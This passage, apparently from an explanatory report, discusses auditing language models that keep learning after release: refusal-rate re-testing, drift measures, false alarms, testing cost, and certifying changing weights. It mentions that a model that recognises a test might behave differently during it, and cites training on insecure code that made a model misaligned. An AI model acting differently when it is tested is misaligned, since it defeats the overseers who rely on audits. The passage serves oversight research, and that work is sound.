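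Developers could also permanently freeze the memories that control the writes and train the network that way. This reduced VisionHOPE's accuracy only slightly, but HOPE's performance dropped more with fixed keys or values, which suggests that language models would be affected more.

### Testing behavior after slow updates

Slow updates can outlast a conversation, so auditing them requires testing behavior as well as recording weights. *SafeAnchor* (2026) describes a procedure for language models that learn one subject area after another. After each stage, the model receives the same 200 harmful requests, and another model judges whether it refuses them. If the refusal rate falls too far below its original level, the procedure trains the model on safety examples for 200 steps and tests it again, adding up to 200 more steps if needed. With an original rate of 90% and a relative tolerance of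 5%, repair would start below 85.5%.

An average can hide changes that cancel out. If an update makes the model answer 12 requests it used to refuse and refuse 12 others it used to answer, the refusal rate stays the same, although 24 of the 200 outcomes changed. *RADE* (2026) therefore proposes measuring the share of requests whose outcome differs between two versions, here 12%. This measure misses answers that become false or harmful, because they still count as answers. *RADE* recommends also scoring the content and adding new requests to the fixed set.

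Some apparent changes are only noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tested models for traits such as self-interest and acceptance of human oversight. Two runs of the same model could give different results, mostly because the model's answers varied. Asking more questions therefore improved precision more than using a better judge would have. The questions also have to cover subjects unrelated to the update. The paper cites an experiment in which training a model to write insecure code made it misaligned on unrelated questions.

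Frequent testing also makes false alarms more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent tests of an unchanged model have a 64% chance of producing at least one. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) points to methods that control false alarms across repeated inspections, but also notes that a procedure can reach more definite verdicts while making more errors.

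Testing could also take far more computation than the learning itself. A block that updates every 2,048 tokens would update 488 times in a million tokens, so asking 200 questions after each update would require 97,600 answers. At 100 tokens per answer, the model would write almost 10 million tokens to check what it learned from reading one million. Testing only before the slowest blocks update, or collecting updates and testing them together, would be more practical.

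A model like HOPE also learns from the test, because its memories change as it reads the questions. Repeated use of the same questions could teach its slower blocks to handle them well, so the auditor should test a copy and discard it afterward. Even then, a model that recognizes a test might behave differently during it, and a fixed set of questions cannot rule that out.

### Approving a model that keeps changing

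Most approval procedures rely on the model in use being the one that reviewers tested. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is that the model loses this certification, since benchmark reports, safety reviews and official approvals all refer to one file. Its solution applies to models stored with 4-bit numbers, where each stored code represents a small range of weights. The running model's weights may change only within these ranges, so the released file never changes.

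This lets reviewers prove that the file is still the approved one, but the running model can behave differently. If a code covers values from 0.25 to 0.35, a weight can grow 31%, from 0.26 to 0.34, without changing the code. Approving the file therefore covers the starting point and the range of possible changes. It would cover the model's later behavior only if reviewers had tested that range.

Other proposals treat approval as a continuing process. *SoftModel* (2026) evaluates a learning system throughout its use, checking what it retains, how much effort it needs to adapt and whether each decision to change it is recorded. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls for checking whether successive updates have preserved safety, separately from whether they have improved capability. Such checks are harder outside the laboratory. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the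 Wild* (2026) notes that large audits need software to select relevant data from actual use, and that this selection can introduce errors.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) advises organizations that use a model run by another company to use a fixed version where possible, record which version produced each answer, and repeat the audit when the provider announces or reveals a change. It also advises them to record the test itself, so that they don't mistake a change in the questions for a change in the model.

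These rules work when a provider replaces one version with another. If a HOPE model learns separately for each user, two people who start with the same release could soon have different models, and a version number would no longer identify which model produced an answer. The record would also have to include the state of the slower memories when the model answered, or the initial weights and everything the model had read since.
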